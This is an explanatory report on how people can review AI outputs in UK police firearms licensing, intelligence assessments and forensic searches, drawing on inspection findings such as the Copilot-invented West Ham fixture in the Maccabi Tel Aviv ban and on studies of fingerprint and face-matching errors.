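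An AI summary might have stated correctly that Davison had committed an assault. A reviewer could have checked it against the crime report, found it accurate and returned the shotgun anyway. The unit misjudged what the assault meant, and nobody effectively challenged that judgement. A tool trained on the unit's earlier decisions could have made things worse, because it would have learned to assess risk as the unit did.

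Under the current guidance, the licensing manager would have to approve the return of the gun, and the review would have to cover Davison's whole history, not just the latest incident. These are useful safeguards, but a busy manager can still approve a bad recommendation. The manager needs time to read the evidence against returning the gun, which should be set out separately from the recommendation.

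After the shootings, the force involved senior officers and supervisors in the daily running of the unit, added posts and gave staff extensive training, according to HMICFRS's *Devon and Cornwall Police has made significant progress on firearms licensing*. The inspectors found that the force had carried out four of the five recommendations from the Independent Office for Police Conduct, which investigates serious complaints and deaths, and disagreed with the wording of the fifth. Nearly all of this work went into people and supervision, which a force would also need to improve before it could rely on staff to check an AI tool.

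### The new national system

Forces keep their licensing records on the National Firearms Licensing Management System, which HMICFRS found to be at the end of its operational life and unfit for purpose. Palantir, an American data company, will supply the replacement. The contract is worth £7.5 million before VAT and runs for five years from September 2026, with options to extend it to 2036, according to the Cabinet Office's procurement record (2026). Shooting UK's *Palantir wins national firearms licensing contract* reports that Palantir beat Accenture and NEC in the final stage.

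The award notice, which the tender-tracking company Stotles reproduces, describes a system in which all 43 forces will record the grant, renewal and revocation of licences. The system will also hold licensing information about explosives and poisons. The published descriptions specify no AI function, but the detailed requirements are in separate tender documents and could include one.

Palantir sells software that could do more than keep records. An older government marketplace listing for its *Application Process Management Platform* describes tools that build risk profiles, turn them into alerts and flags, and route applications according to a customer's rules. No public evidence links that product to the licensing contract. Before the new system goes live, forces should ask whether it can score or rank people, whether that function is switched on, and who can switch it on later.

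There is also no published evidence that any force in England and Wales uses AI to assess suitability. The Home Office and College guidance, Freeman's account of the inspection and the contract notices do not mention any such use. A unit might still be trying a general summarising tool on its files without announcing it. For now, reviewing AI in licensing is a design exercise, and forces can decide on the checks before they buy a tool.

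That design would matter more in a national system. HMICFRS wants a single licensing authority to replace the 38 units by September 2029. This would remove many of the inconsistencies between areas, but one bad rule in a national risk flag could affect every licence holder in England and Wales on the same day.

### Five thousand false flags

Suppose a force proposes an AI flag for holders who might kill someone. England and Wales had 468,606 certificate holders in the latest police figures, rounded here to 500,000. If the flag wrongly marks 1% of them, it produces about 5,000 false flags. Murders with legally held guns average about four a year. Even if a different holder committed each murder and the flag identified all of those holders, only about one flag in 1,250 would be correct.

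The result is very different if the flag looks for something both common and recorded. Suppose, using invented figures, that 1% of holders have a new police record that should trigger a review, and that the flag finds 90% of those holders.

| What the flag looks for | Holders who fit | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person who will commit murder this year | 4 | 4 | 5,000 | 0.08% |
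| A new record that should trigger a review | 5,000 | 4,500 | 4,950 | 48% |

The number of false flags barely changes, but nearly half of all flags are now correct. Reviewers can identify the correct ones by opening the record and checking whether it concerns the holder. They could not check a prediction that the holder will kill someone in this way, because no record would show whether it is true.

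HMICFRS's *Firearms licensing missing the mark*, from 2015, reports that 21 forces reviewed over 7,000 cases and revoked 260 licences, or fewer than one in 26. Those cases may not represent all holders, and a revocation doesn't prove that someone was dangerous. Still, an officer reviewing similar cases will clear most of the people involved, and the experiments on rare targets suggest that she'll become less willing to object as she goes.

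If each false flag takes three hours to resolve, 5,000 of them would take 15,000 hours, which is about as much time as 11 full-time reviewers can spend on checks in a year. If the tool ran every month and its errors fell on people at random each time, 11% of holders, or more than 50,000 people, would get at least one false flag in a year. The real number would probably be lower because the same records would keep causing the same errors, but then the same people would face repeated reviews.

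Murders are also so rare that they are a very poor measure of a reviewer's work. If the 39 known deaths were separate incidents and all 38 units were the same size and equally good, each unit would average about one death in ten years, and about 36% of units would have none by chance. A unit whose decisions were twice as dangerous would still have roughly a 13% chance of going a decade without a death, which could lead its manager to sincerely believe that the system was working.

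Davison alone killed five people, so there were fewer incidents than deaths, which makes the comparison between units even weaker. The police cannot learn from refusals either, because nobody finds out what a refused applicant would have done with a gun. Whether a person later kills also does not show how carefully the reviewer made the decision. Managers should therefore judge her on whether she caught errors she could have found at the time, such as a call-out missing from the summary or a medical report that belonged to someone else.

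The same figures rule out a tool that claims to predict murder. Four cases a year are far too few to test it, and a unit would have to wait decades to learn whether it had missed half the cases.

### Delay, unfair refusal and public safety

Shooting groups have good reason to complain about delay. In a survey by BASC, only 45% of new grants took less than six months and 28% took over a year. Its head of firearms, Martin Parker, told Shooting UK that the slowest forces concentrate on renewals and take one to two years, sometimes more, to grant new certificates. Until recently the national figures combined grants and renewals, which can hide long waits for grants. In the year to October 2025, for example, Devon and Cornwall Police completed 80% of all its work within 112 days, but only 48% of grants, according to its *Public data slides November 2025* (2025).

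They also worry that police will treat people unfairly. Gamekeepers need guns for their work, and the National Gamekeepers' Organisation says an applicant's treatment can depend on which member of staff handles the case. It fears that stricter medical rules could discourage certificate holders from seeking help. An AI flag triggered by the word "depression" could have the same effect, although under the guidance a past illness does not automatically make someone unsuitable. In its *BSSC response to the HMICFRS report* (2026), the British Shooting Sports Council accepts that the licensing process needs fundamental reform but wants separate evidence for any change in the law.

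The Gun Control Network (2026), a campaign group, says that governments have tinkered with the system despite repeated warnings. It also points out that when women are shot dead, the gun is usually legal. That pattern is a strong argument for taking domestic abuse records seriously even when there is no conviction. AOAV found that police in different areas asked applicants for different information, so a warning sign that comes up in one area might never come up in another.

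BASC (2025) considers licensing "highly effective at preserving public safety" despite its inconsistencies, while Freeman calls the system unfit for purpose and says that action can't wait for further tragedies. The two positions are hard to test against each other because murders are so rare that it is hard to tell how many a better system would prevent.

The two sides want much the same review design, though. An invented threat and a missing threat are both material errors, and an officer can find either by comparing the summary with the file. A force should count both kinds of error and give reviewers no reason to prefer one. Staff will refuse doubtful applications if managers criticise them only for approving people, and will approve those applications if managers criticise them only for delay.

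Licensing delays affect public safety as well as service. A first-time applicant who waits 18 months has no gun under that application, so the delay mainly affects him. But a certificate holder whose renewal is late usually still has his guns, even though the police may not have checked him fully for more than five years. Campaigners therefore have as much reason as shooters to want renewals done on time.

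### A review path for grants

For a new application, the enquiry officer should read the original police records before she opens any AI summary, and write down what she wants to ask at the visit. Many applicants have little or no police history, so this will often take only a few minutes and the unit won't need a summary. AI is most useful for long files, where it can produce a timeline with a link to each entry. The officer then compares the timeline with her own notes and the full list of records.

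After the visit, she checks the parts of any transcript she plans to rely on against the recording. The partner's interview should go into a restricted part of the file that the letter-drafting tool can't access. If the case depends on an allegation that no court has tested, the applicant should get a chance to comment, unless that would put someone at risk or compromise an investigation. He can often spot a false match faster than anyone in the unit.

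Someone other than the officer should make the decision, with access to every source. The case goes to the licensing manager if the officer and the decision-maker disagree, or if it meets the Home Office definition of high risk. Refusals should get the same quality of check as high-risk approvals, because a wrongly refused applicant may lose their job and an appeal takes time.

### A review path for renewals

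Certificates last five years, so England and Wales should have about 94,000 renewals a year, or roughly ten per unit each working day. Suppose eight of the ten are simple and take five minutes each to check, and the other two take 40 minutes each. Checking the AI's work would then take a unit two hours a day. An average unit could probably find that time if the tool saved more time than it took up, but a unit with a large backlog might have to start with a small share of its renewals.

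The most useful AI output here is a list of what has changed since the last decision, such as new police records, new medical information and different referees. The Home Office expects police to explore why referees have changed, and a tool can easily flag these changes. Fixed rules, not a general risk score, should determine which renewals go into the fast queue. Any adverse record, missing document or uncertain match should take a case out of that queue.

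Whenever the tool reports "nothing found", the reviewer needs to see which databases it searched, when, and under which names and addresses, so that she can spot errors such as a misspelt surname. The unit should also send a random sample of fast-queue cases for a full check, and limit complex cases to the number its supervisors can read. When they reach that limit, the unit needs more supervisors, because relabelling cases as low risk would only hide the shortage.

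### A review path for new information

Police must keep assessing holders between renewals. Other parts of the force can notify the licensing unit of new incidents, by hand or automatically, or the unit can run regular checks of its own. An AI tool could help by finding holders in incident reports that spell a name wrongly or mention only an address. The review would go like this:

1. Confirm who the record is about. A father and son may share a name and a farmhouse, and only one of them may hold a certificate. A violent relative in the house still matters, but for a different reason.
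2. Decide the same day whether the guns can safely stay where they are. The holder may agree to surrender them, and police can seize them if there is an immediate threat to life.
3. Read the whole history. An allegation of domestic abuse or violence requires a full review, not just a look at the latest incident.
4. Speak to the people who know, including the partner in confidence, and hear the holder's account when it is safe to do so.
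5. Record the decision and the reasons. If there is evidence of violence or another of the most serious factors, the licensing manager must approve any decision to let the holder keep his guns or have them back.

Only a person should close an alert that the tool raises. Staff could not properly review 5,000 vague warnings about dangerous people, so alerts should be limited to specific events, such as an arrest, a domestic abuse report or a doctor's concern. When an alert is about the wrong person, the officer should correct the match so that the error doesn't recur, and police should promptly return any guns they have taken.

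How quickly a force responds to an alert depends on who is on duty. Devon and Cornwall aims to deal with alerts and intelligence within 24 hours, or 72 hours from Friday to Monday. The College expects every force to have someone available at all times who can make an urgent revocation decision. If an AI tool sends an alert at nine on a Friday night, the force needs to make sure it reaches that person before Monday morning.

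## Reviewing AI in intelligence assessments

An intelligence assessment gives a commander the police's view of what is probably happening or about to happen, and how sure they are. It usually starts with short reports from people who may or may not be reliable, such as a patrol officer, an informant or an anonymous caller. Staff grade each report, analysts compare the reports and reach a judgement, and the commander decides what to do. An intelligence reviewer often can't open a file and read what happened, as a licensing officer usually can, so she depends on the grades and careful wording that colleagues attached to each report, and an AI summary can easily lose both.

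### Grades and probability words

UK police grade intelligence with a scheme called 3x5x2, named after the number of options in each of its three parts. The College of Policing explains the scheme in its national guidance.

| Part | Options |
|---|---|
| Source | 1: reliable; 2: untested; 3: not reliable |
| Information | A: known directly to the source; B: known indirectly but corroborated; C: known indirectly; D: no means of assessing it; E: suspected to be false |
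| Handling | P: sharing permitted; C: sharing permitted with conditions |

A 1A report comes from a reliable source who directly saw or heard what they reported, while a 2C report comes from an untested source repeating what somebody else said.

Analysts then state their conclusions in the words of the "probability yardstick", which the government's Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment publishes.

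| Phrase | Approximate probability |
|---|---|
| Remote chance | 0–5% |
| Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Realistic possibility | 40% to just under 50% |
| Likely or probable | 55–75% |
| Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Almost certain | 95% or more |

A "realistic possibility" is slightly less likely than not. If an LLM changes it to "likely", the sentence still reads well but now means that the event will probably happen. Analysts also say how confident they are in the judgement itself, because a "likely" based on ten good reports is more reliable than one based on a single rumour.

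### What a summary can lose

Suppose a force holds three reports about a man called Lee Marsh.

- 2C: a caller heard from a friend that Marsh keeps a handgun at his brother's flat.
- 1A: an officer saw Marsh leaving the flat on 4 May.
- 2D: an anonymous message says Marsh "has a gun at his brother's".

An LLM produces this summary: "Multiple sources confirm that Marsh, who has a previous firearms conviction, keeps a handgun at his brother's flat. Officers saw him there on 4 May."

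The tool has left out the grades and used "confirm" for two weak reports that may both come from the same friend. The only solid report is the officer's. The officer didn't see a gun, but placing the sighting beside the claim about a gun makes that claim seem more certain. None of the three reports mentions a conviction, so the tool may have invented it or taken it from another Lee Marsh. Officers who read this before a search would expect an armed man with a criminal record.

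Many tools search a force's records first and write from what they find, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. Calder and colleagues note that this reduces made-up content but doesn't prevent it, because the search can fail or the model can misuse the results. A list of sources under the summary shows which records the tool retrieved, but the reviewer still has to check whether each sentence came from them.

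### The match that never took place

On 6 November 2025 Aston Villa played the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv in Birmingham, with no away fans. On 16 October Birmingham's safety advisory group, which brings together the council, police and others to advise on events, had recommended barring away fans at the urging of West Midlands Police. The home secretary then asked the policing inspectorate to examine the force's evidence. The inspectorate's report, *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups* (Cooke, 2026), drew on about 200 documents and 20 interviews.

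Three levels of commander ran the operation. A gold commander sets the strategy, a silver commander turns it into a plan, and bronze commanders each run a part of it, such as intelligence. Craig Guildford was the chief constable. In a letter to MPs, Guildford (2026) gave the route that one false claim took through the force:

1. On 5 September the intelligence manager used Microsoft Copilot to find out when Maccabi had last played in the UK. A football officer also searched Google. The Copilot result reached the silver commander by email that day.
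2. The silver commander noted it in his plan.
3. On 17 September the intelligence manager briefed it to the first gold meeting.
4. On 23 October it went into a written report for the safety advisory group, which gave Maccabi's last UK match as a game against West Ham on 9 November 2023.

That match never happened. West Ham did play that evening, but against the Greek club Olympiacos in a different competition.

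The claim stood for 48 days, although anyone could have disproved it in a couple of minutes by checking a fixture list. The intelligence manager could have done so before passing the result on. The silver commander could have asked where the result came from and compared it with the football officer's search. Anyone at the gold meeting could have suggested calling the Metropolitan Police. That call would have been useful even if nobody doubted the fixture, because the Metropolitan Police would have policed a match at West Ham and known how the Maccabi fans behaved.

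The bronze commander for intelligence was probably the best-placed reviewer but took no part in preparing the report. Cooke found that some of the material had not passed through the force's intelligence structure, so the force had not properly validated it. The report was nevertheless approved at the force's most senior level.

The people who had to answer for the claim then didn't know where it came from. The Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026), a report by MPs, describes how Guildford blamed "social media scraping" on 1 December and a Google search on 6 January, and denied each time that AI was responsible. He says he learned about Copilot on 9 January, 18 weeks after the search. The committee accepted that he hadn't intentionally misled it, but criticised his "remarkable lack of professional curiosity". If the email of 5 September had said "from Copilot, not checked",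 and the plan and the report had kept those words, nobody would have needed to investigate the claim's source.

### Eight statements compared with the record

Most of the written report concerned disorder in Amsterdam in November 2024, when Maccabi played Ajax. Cooke compared the report with official Dutch documents and interviews with Dutch police, and listed eight inaccuracies.

| What the report stated | What inspectors found | Type of error |
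|---|---|---|
| Maccabi played West Ham in 2023 | No such match | Invented |
| 5,000 officers policed the Amsterdam disorder | Dutch police said 1,200; the force's own record said about 2,000; Dutch police had mentioned 5,000 for a match in Paris | Probably two events merged |
| Over 200 fans had links to the Israeli military | Several sources run together and stated as fact | Sources merged, doubt removed |
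| 500–600 fans targeted Muslim communities | Fans targeted individuals, and no significant disorder occurred outside the city centre | Overstated |
| These fans tore down Palestinian flags | Dutch police described one flag; official reports record three incidents involving flags | Overstated |
| They seriously assaulted Muslim taxi drivers | One report of an assault on one driver, plus damage to vehicles | One became several |
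| They threw members of the public into the river | Someone threw a Maccabi fan into a canal, apparently members of a pro-Palestinian group | Victim and attacker swapped |
| Several officers suffered injuries | One officer lost some hearing | One became several |

Seven of the eight have a real event or figure behind them, so they would pass a quick search. The search would confirm that there had been violence in Amsterdam, with taxis, flags and someone in the water. Only a reader who opened the record and checked who did what to whom would find that the report had reversed the roles in the canal incident.

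Cooke attributes only the West Ham match to Copilot. The Home Affairs Committee later saw confidential evidence that some of the key claims about Amsterdam also came from a Copilot query, and that the gold commander's 10 October letter to the safety advisory group included some of this material. The committee doesn't identify which of the remaining errors came from the tool and which came from officers. An LLM could easily have swapped the people in the canal incident, but so could an officer who already believed that Maccabi fans were the aggressors.

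### Faults in the force's own work

Cooke concluded that confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes, affected the content of the force's assessment and how strongly it made its case. The force spoke only to Dutch police, although Maccabi had since played in other European countries. It didn't consult Birmingham's Jewish community before recommending the ban. It had intelligence that some local people wanted to "arm themselves" against the visiting fans, but its evidence to the group focused on the danger from the fans. Cooke found nothing to suggest that antisemitism played a part.

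Poor records made these faults hard to correct. Nobody recorded the online meeting with Dutch commanders on 1 October. The officer who attended typed up his handwritten notes eight days later and disposed of the originals. People's accounts of the meeting now differ, and inspectors couldn't establish what the Dutch police had said. By mid-October, a reviewer tracing a claim to that meeting would have had only the typed notes to check.

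In *Police use of AI*, Anna Cardoso (2026) of the campaign group Liberty puts much more of the blame on AI, writing that the ban "was based on intelligence hallucinated by Microsoft's Copilot". The dates don't support this very well. The group recommended the ban on 16 October, after a police briefing that did not repeat the written inaccuracies, and first learned of the West Ham match from the report for its meeting on 24 October. However, that meeting was meant to consider the question afresh, and Cooke points out that the inaccuracies would have been in commanders' minds when they made their recommendation.

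The force would almost certainly have made the same recommendation without the West Ham claim. The claims about Amsterdam mattered much more, because the committee identifies the force's view of that disorder as the "tipping point". Copilot supplied some of them, but the force already had Dutch reports that contradicted the account of the canal incident and the number of injured officers. It also had a review by the national football policing unit. According to LBC, the review was finished two days before the date of the written report and called a reduced number of away fans the "least worst" option.

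The safety advisory group could also have caught some of this. The committee criticises the group for accepting the recommendation on so little evidence that it had to ask for more afterwards. Cooke notes that the force sent more representatives to the meetings than usual, and more senior ones. A council official must have found it hard to ask them for their sources.

### What changed

Guildford retired in January 2026. The JC, a Jewish newspaper, reports that his temporary replacement, Scott Green, suspended Copilot and promised training. The suspension was still in place in early March, according to Police Oracle's *Police chief ‘absolutely determined’ to learn lessons from Maccabi away fans ban* (2026). The force already had a policy on who could use Copilot and for what, according to minutes quoted by The JC. The committee saw evidence that the use of Copilot in this case was unauthorised.

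The Independent Office for Police Conduct (2026) is investigating Guildford, a senior officer and a staff member for possible gross misconduct, and two other officers for possible misconduct. The staff member allegedly took inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of briefings. The investigators have not yet decided whether anyone has a case to answer.

The inspectorate published its full report in September. Police Professional's *Government must review public safety at events, says inspectorate* (2026) lists the report's recommendations on AI. The College of Policing should update its intelligence guidance to cover AI, and chief constables should apply "robust quality assurance checks" to intelligence that AI helped to produce. New guidance for safety advisory groups should tell members to declare their use of AI and always have a person verify its output.

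Declaring AI use would have helped in Birmingham, but a general instruction to verify claims might not have. Several people who could have checked the West Ham claim did not catch it, and each may have assumed that someone else had checked it. Guidance needs to specify who checks, which claims they check and which records they use.

### Why a reviewer may never find the truth

The reviewer can usually establish only that an assessment matches the reports behind it and is no more certain than they are. A reviewer can check a fixture list to find out whether a match took place, but has no similar list for checking whether Lee Marsh has a gun.

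She may not be allowed to see those reports. If one comes from an informant, the unit that handles the informant may have to check the claim and tell her only whether the summary is accurate and what grade the report has. Showing everyone the originals would risk leaks. The West Midlands report included sensitive intelligence that the force should have removed, and someone leaked it to the media.

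Deadlines also make review harder. A football match has a fixed date, and in this case Aston Villa asked for the decisive meeting to be held earlier. The force then met the local Jewish community only after making its recommendation, too late for the community's views to influence it.

Repetition makes a false claim more convincing. Suppose analysts think there is a 20% chance that Marsh has a gun, and a report that he has one is three times as likely if he does as if he doesn't. One such report raises the chance to 43%, a "realistic possibility". Three independent reports raise it to 87%, or "highly likely". If the second and third only repeat the first, the chance should stay at 43%. If an LLM summarises all three as "multiple reports", an analyst can't tell from the summary whether they are independent, and may move the assessment up two bands because of one rumour.

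Claims also change as they pass from one document to the next. Calder and colleagues describe systems in which an LLM corrects the spelling in a machine transcript and decides who said what. If it attributes a witness's guess to the suspect, the guess reads as an admission. A second tool may put the admission in a summary, and a third may find that it corroborates another statement. Calder and colleagues list finding corroboration among 15 policing tasks for LLMs. By then, only the original recording will show the mistake.

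A mistake at the intelligence stage can affect a later charging decision or trial, and correcting it may not remove its influence. Calder and colleagues observe that magistrates who rule evidence inadmissible must disregard it but may still be swayed by it. A false claim may influence a commander in much the same way even after it is corrected, so the commander should reconsider the decision using the corrected evidence instead of just deleting the false sentence.

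A slanted request to an AI tool can do harm even if every sentence in the output is true. Cardoso describes a detective in Derbyshire who allegedly told a chatbot to write briefings that would ensure prosecutors authorised charges. Several rape convictions are now under review. A reviewer can't detect this kind of slant from the output alone, so the force needs to keep the instructions too.

### Checking 24 claims

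Suppose an LLM has helped write a two-page assessment that contains 24 factual claims. If each has a 5% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, there is a 71% chance that at least one is wrong. Reading the pages for plausibility is therefore a poor check. The times below are estimates, which a force should replace with its own.

| Step | Minutes |
|---|---|
| Number the claims and mark the eight that the decision depends on | 10 |
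| Trace those eight to original records, at five minutes each | 40 |
| Confirm a source and grade for the other 16, at one minute each | 16 |
| Search for contrary evidence | 20 |
| Record what could not be checked, and correct the wording | 10 |
| Total | 96 |

The reviewer marks each claim that might change the commander's decision if it were false. In the West Midlands report, she would mark the claims about who attacked whom in Amsterdam. Someone other than the author should do this, because an author who is sure of the conclusion may not see which claims it depends on.

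Tracing a claim means opening the first record of it, not another summary. Links to the sources make this much faster. The reviewer compares the people, numbers, dates and places in the claim with those in the record, then compares the grade and the probability wording. She also notes how the source knew the information. If two of the eight claims come from the same caller, they count as one piece of evidence. At five minutes per claim, she could have corrected the claims about the canal incident and the officers' injuries in ten minutes, using reports the force already had.

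She would probably put the West Ham match among the 16 background claims. One minute is enough to look for it in a fixture list. If she can't find a source for a background claim in the time allowed, she should cut the claim, since the decision doesn't depend on it. Authors who know this may leave such claims out, which makes the assessment quicker to check.

To search for contrary evidence, a reviewer first asks what she would expect to find if the claim were false, and where. For example, if Maccabi fans regularly attacked local people, police in other cities should have noticed, so it would count against the claim if they hadn't. Other forces can take days to return calls, so she should call them before she starts tracing the claim to its source. An LLM can help look for contrary passages in a large file, but if it finds none, the file may still contain some.

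The last step is to tell the commander what remains uncertain. A useful note might read, "The number of Dutch officers is unconfirmed. Our email gives 2,000, but nobody kept the original notes." This takes less than a minute to write and warns readers against quoting 5,000 as fact. If one of the eight important claims fails or can't be checked, the author has to reconsider the conclusion and may have to lower it on the probability scale.

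Each assessment takes 96 minutes to check, so a reviewer with six hours a day can check three. If the intelligence desk has only an hour before its deadline, she can spend ten minutes marking the claims, 25 tracing the five most important, 15 looking for contrary evidence and ten recording the gaps. She should then cut the other 19 claims or label them unchecked. She should not drop the search for contrary evidence first, because that would leave the force exposed to the confirmation bias that inspectors found in Birmingham.

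This method won't find a threat that the assessment leaves out. To find one, someone has to look through the reports the tool didn't use, or at least a sample of them.

### Searching across forces

Computer Weekly's *Inside police plans to share intelligence and crime data across the UK* (2026) describes plans for a huge increase in data sharing between police forces. Tools being developed with Palantir would let investigators use AI to analyse mobile phone data and process other sensitive information.

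There is a good argument for using AI to search and compare police records. Before Ian Huntley murdered two girls in Soham in 2002, Humberside Police had received a series of allegations of sexual offences against him. A vetting check for his job as a school caretaker in Cambridgeshire did not reveal them. An AI search that compares names, aliases, addresses and phone numbers across all forces could find links that no analyst has time to look for. Thomas Barrett, a data protection lawyer, adds that AI could reconcile conflicting records sooner, which matters when police might arrest someone on a warrant that a court has already withdrawn.

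These are strong reasons to use AI to find records, but a bigger search also finds more false links. If a search of one force's records wrongly links a suspect to two strangers, the same search of 43 similar forces will produce about 86 false links. True links will probably grow more slowly, because many offenders are known mainly to their local force. Barrett also warns that forces hold decades of data, collected under different standards in incompatible systems. Two forces may each hold a copy of the same informant's report, and the copies would look like two separate reports once the forces share their files.

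Pooling a lot of data doesn't guarantee useful results. Cardoso describes a database built by Bristol City Council and Avon and Somerset Police that held data on over 90% of Bristol's population. Two of the models that used it to give people risk scores ran for years before the organisations shut them down as inaccurate.

A shared system should therefore return original records, each with its grade, handling code, date and the originating force's reference number. Copies of the same report should appear as one report. An analyst can then judge most proposed links in minutes by comparing two records. If handling conditions prevent her from opening one, she needs a named person to call in the force that holds it. Corrections have to reach everywhere the original claim went. In Birmingham, someone would have had to correct an email, a plan, a briefing and a report. In a national system, the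 force that withdraws a claim needs a list of everyone who received it.

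## Reviewing AI in forensic work

A forensic examiner can usually compare two items side by side, which an intelligence reviewer often can't do. The items might be a fingermark from a window and the suspect's print, or a face on camera and a custody photograph. But when software has searched thousands or millions of records for the ones most like the item from the scene, even the wrong candidates tend to look like matches.

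### What the tools hand over

Most forensic search tools return a list of candidates ranked by the software's similarity score. Other tools sort a large collection and flag the items that seem relevant.

| Tool | What the examiner sees | Error the format invites |
|---|---|---|
| Fingerprint search | The mark from the scene and a ranked list of prints with scores | Accepting a lookalike near the top, or hurrying past the true match lower down |
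| Face search | An image of the unknown person and a gallery of similar faces | Choosing the best likeness when the person isn't there |
| Footwear search | A mark or image and the shoe patterns that resemble it | Treating the same model of shoe as the same shoe |
| Ballistic search | Marks on a fired bullet or cartridge case, with ranked images from other incidents | Treating marks that many guns leave as the marks of one gun |
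| Sorting of phone data | Messages or images that the software has flagged or grouped | Never opening a relevant item that the software left out |

The face searches discussed here are retrospective. Police run them after an incident to identify suspects, and sometimes missing or dead people, according to the Home Office factsheet *Police use of facial recognition* (2025). The examiner has time to study the images, unlike an officer responding to a live camera alert in the street.

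### Fingerprint lists

Dror and Wertheim (2011), in *Quantified Assessment of AFIS Contextual Information on Accuracy and Reliability*, tested whether the order of a candidate list affects the experts who check it. They gave 23 qualified examiners 160 fingermarks of medium or low quality, each with a list of 10 or 20 candidates in which the true match was at or near the top, at or near the bottom, or absent. The examiners made 55,200 comparisons as part of their normal work, without knowing they were in an experiment, which makes the results more convincing than those of most studies in this field.

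The examiners failed to identify 27.4% of the true matches, either by excluding them or by calling them inconclusive. The match's position in the list made no overall difference to this rate. But examiners spent longer on the matching print when it came first, and those who made a quick comparison were more likely to miss it if it was lower down. They also made 49 false identifications, mostly near the top of the list. Dror and Wertheim thought 37 of these may have been clerical slips, such as double-clicking, but the other 12 were also concentrated near the top.

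Similarity alone could explain this pattern, because the software puts the most similar prints first. Dror and Wertheim reject that explanation because some false identifications occurred when the true match was further down the same list. That evidence isn't conclusive, since a lookalike can fool an examiner whether or not the right print comes later. Their second experiment provides better evidence, because they shuffled some of the lists and the 31 false identifications were again concentrated near the top.

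However, shuffling the list may lead examiners to miss more true matches. This happened in the second experiment but not in a third. A bureau that shuffles its lists should therefore measure misses as well as false identifications.

These experiments used a database of about 3,000 people's prints. Current systems search tens of millions, which makes close lookalikes more likely. The FBI wrongly linked Brandon Mayfield to the 2004 Madrid train bombings partly because his print was so similar to the mark, and it took a search of a huge database to find a print that similar.

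*Accuracy and Reproducibility of Latent Print Decisions on Comparisons from Searches* (2025) tested whether larger databases have led to more false identifications. The researchers gave 156 practising examiners pairs of prints from searches of the FBI's current system. The examiners wrongly identified 0.2% of the non-matching pairs as matches, compared with 0.1% in a 2011 study summarised by the Office of Justice Programs. One participant made most of these errors in the 2025 study, and the rate for everyone else was around 0.1% or less. The researchers found no evidence of an increase and suggest that precautions some agencies take with these searches may be working.

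Missed matches were much more common. Examiners identified 62.6% of the true pairs and wrongly excluded 4.2%. They called the rest inconclusive or judged the mark too poor to use.

The software can also miss the right person before an examiner sees anything. CSAFE (2025), a US forensic statistics centre, reports that the correct source appeared in the top ten search results only 41.7% of the time. If examiners then identified 62.6% of the matches they saw, the process would name the right person for about 26% of marks. This estimate is rough because the two studies used different prints, but it shows why an empty search result is weak evidence that someone isn't in the database.

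Failing to identify the source of a fingerprint can leave an innocent person in prison. *Fingerprint evidence in exoneration cases* describes James Blackmon, who was convicted of murder in 1988 although examiners had excluded him as the source of a print from the bathroom where the crime took place. Examiners eventually reported that the print belonged to James Leach, and a court cleared Blackmon in 2019. The same research found 23 cases in which examiners missed an identification because they had no suitable candidate to compare. A report of an unsuccessful search should therefore state which database the unit searched and how many candidates the examiner looked at.

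### Faces

The average person makes errors in 20% to 30% of comparisons between unfamiliar faces, according to *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition*, and many professionals do no better. *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (White, Dunn and colleagues, 2015) tested staff who compared faces at the Australian passport office. For each applicant, participants had 18 seconds to compare the applicant's photograph with eight candidates that face recognition software had picked from more than a million passport images. Half the sets of candidates included an older photograph of the applicant.

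| Group | People | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained students and members of the public | 48 | 47.6% |
| Passport staff with limited training | 24 | 48.1% |
| Specialist facial examiners | 7 | 69.1% |

The passport staff checked about 60 lists a day in their normal jobs, yet did no better than untrained people. Years of service made no difference. Individual scores ranged from 20% to 85%. The specialists chose the wrong face less often than everyone else but missed the right one just as often. Similarly, the experienced radiologists resisted false alarms better than omissions. There were only seven specialists, so the size of their advantage is uncertain. Real passport checks involve far fewer matches than this test, so the low-prevalence effect would probably make people miss more of them.

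Face recognition software has improved greatly since then. For *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) ran a research system on 78 difficult pairs of faces. It got every pair right, so they had to insert six mistakes to test whether people would catch them. White and colleagues' accuracy figures are therefore a poor guide to how well today's software and examiners perform together. Their comparison between groups still matters, because police need reviewers who can catch the errors that remain.

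An algorithm's answer changes how similar two faces look to a person. Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, asked 376 volunteers to judge 12 pairs of faces, and analysed the answers of 343. Some volunteers saw each pair with a label, supposedly from a computer or another person, stating that the faces were the same or different. Each pair had the label "same" for some of these volunteers and "different" for others, so the labels carried no useful information.

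| Label | True matches accepted | Non-matches accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 19% |
| "Same person" | 72% | 25% |
| "Different people" | 66% | 17% |

The volunteers could tell faces apart about as well with labels as without, but the labels changed how similar two faces had to look before the volunteers called them a match. Labels from people and computers influenced them equally, although more of them had said they distrusted people. Telling an examiner to look harder is unlikely to correct the labels' influence, because she is already looking at the faces. Hiding the label until she has decided makes more sense.

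As Agudo and colleagues found with mock criminal cases, recording a decision before seeing the software's answer doesn't fully protect it. Hua and colleagues had 129 people judge each pair of faces alone, then showed them the software's answer and let them change theirs. Everyone knew the software was right 92.3% of the time. Seeing its answers raised overall accuracy from 65.3% to 78.9%, but when it was wrong, many people abandoned a correct answer. On those pairs, accuracy fell by 31% among people given ten seconds to look at the faces, and by about 45% among those given two or five. People who had been guessing were the most likely to switch.

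Those figures probably overstate the problem for forensic work. The faces disappeared before the software's answer appeared, so participants could not look at them again, whereas an examiner can. Participants also had no known expertise, and each saw only six software errors.

There are still reasons to involve a person, even though the software scores 92% alone and 79% with human help. The test used photographs much better than most surveillance images, and a search returns a best candidate even when the offender isn't in the database. Hua and colleagues also cite research in which combining the separate decisions of people and algorithms gave better results than either alone.

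### Shoes and guns

In footwear work, a database can help identify the model of shoe that left a mark. Linking the mark to one particular shoe requires a distinctive feature that appears in both, such as a cut or a worn patch. Suppose one in 500 of a city's 250,000 men owns a certain trainer. A correct pattern match still leaves 500 men, so it is only a lead unless the examiner also finds such a feature.

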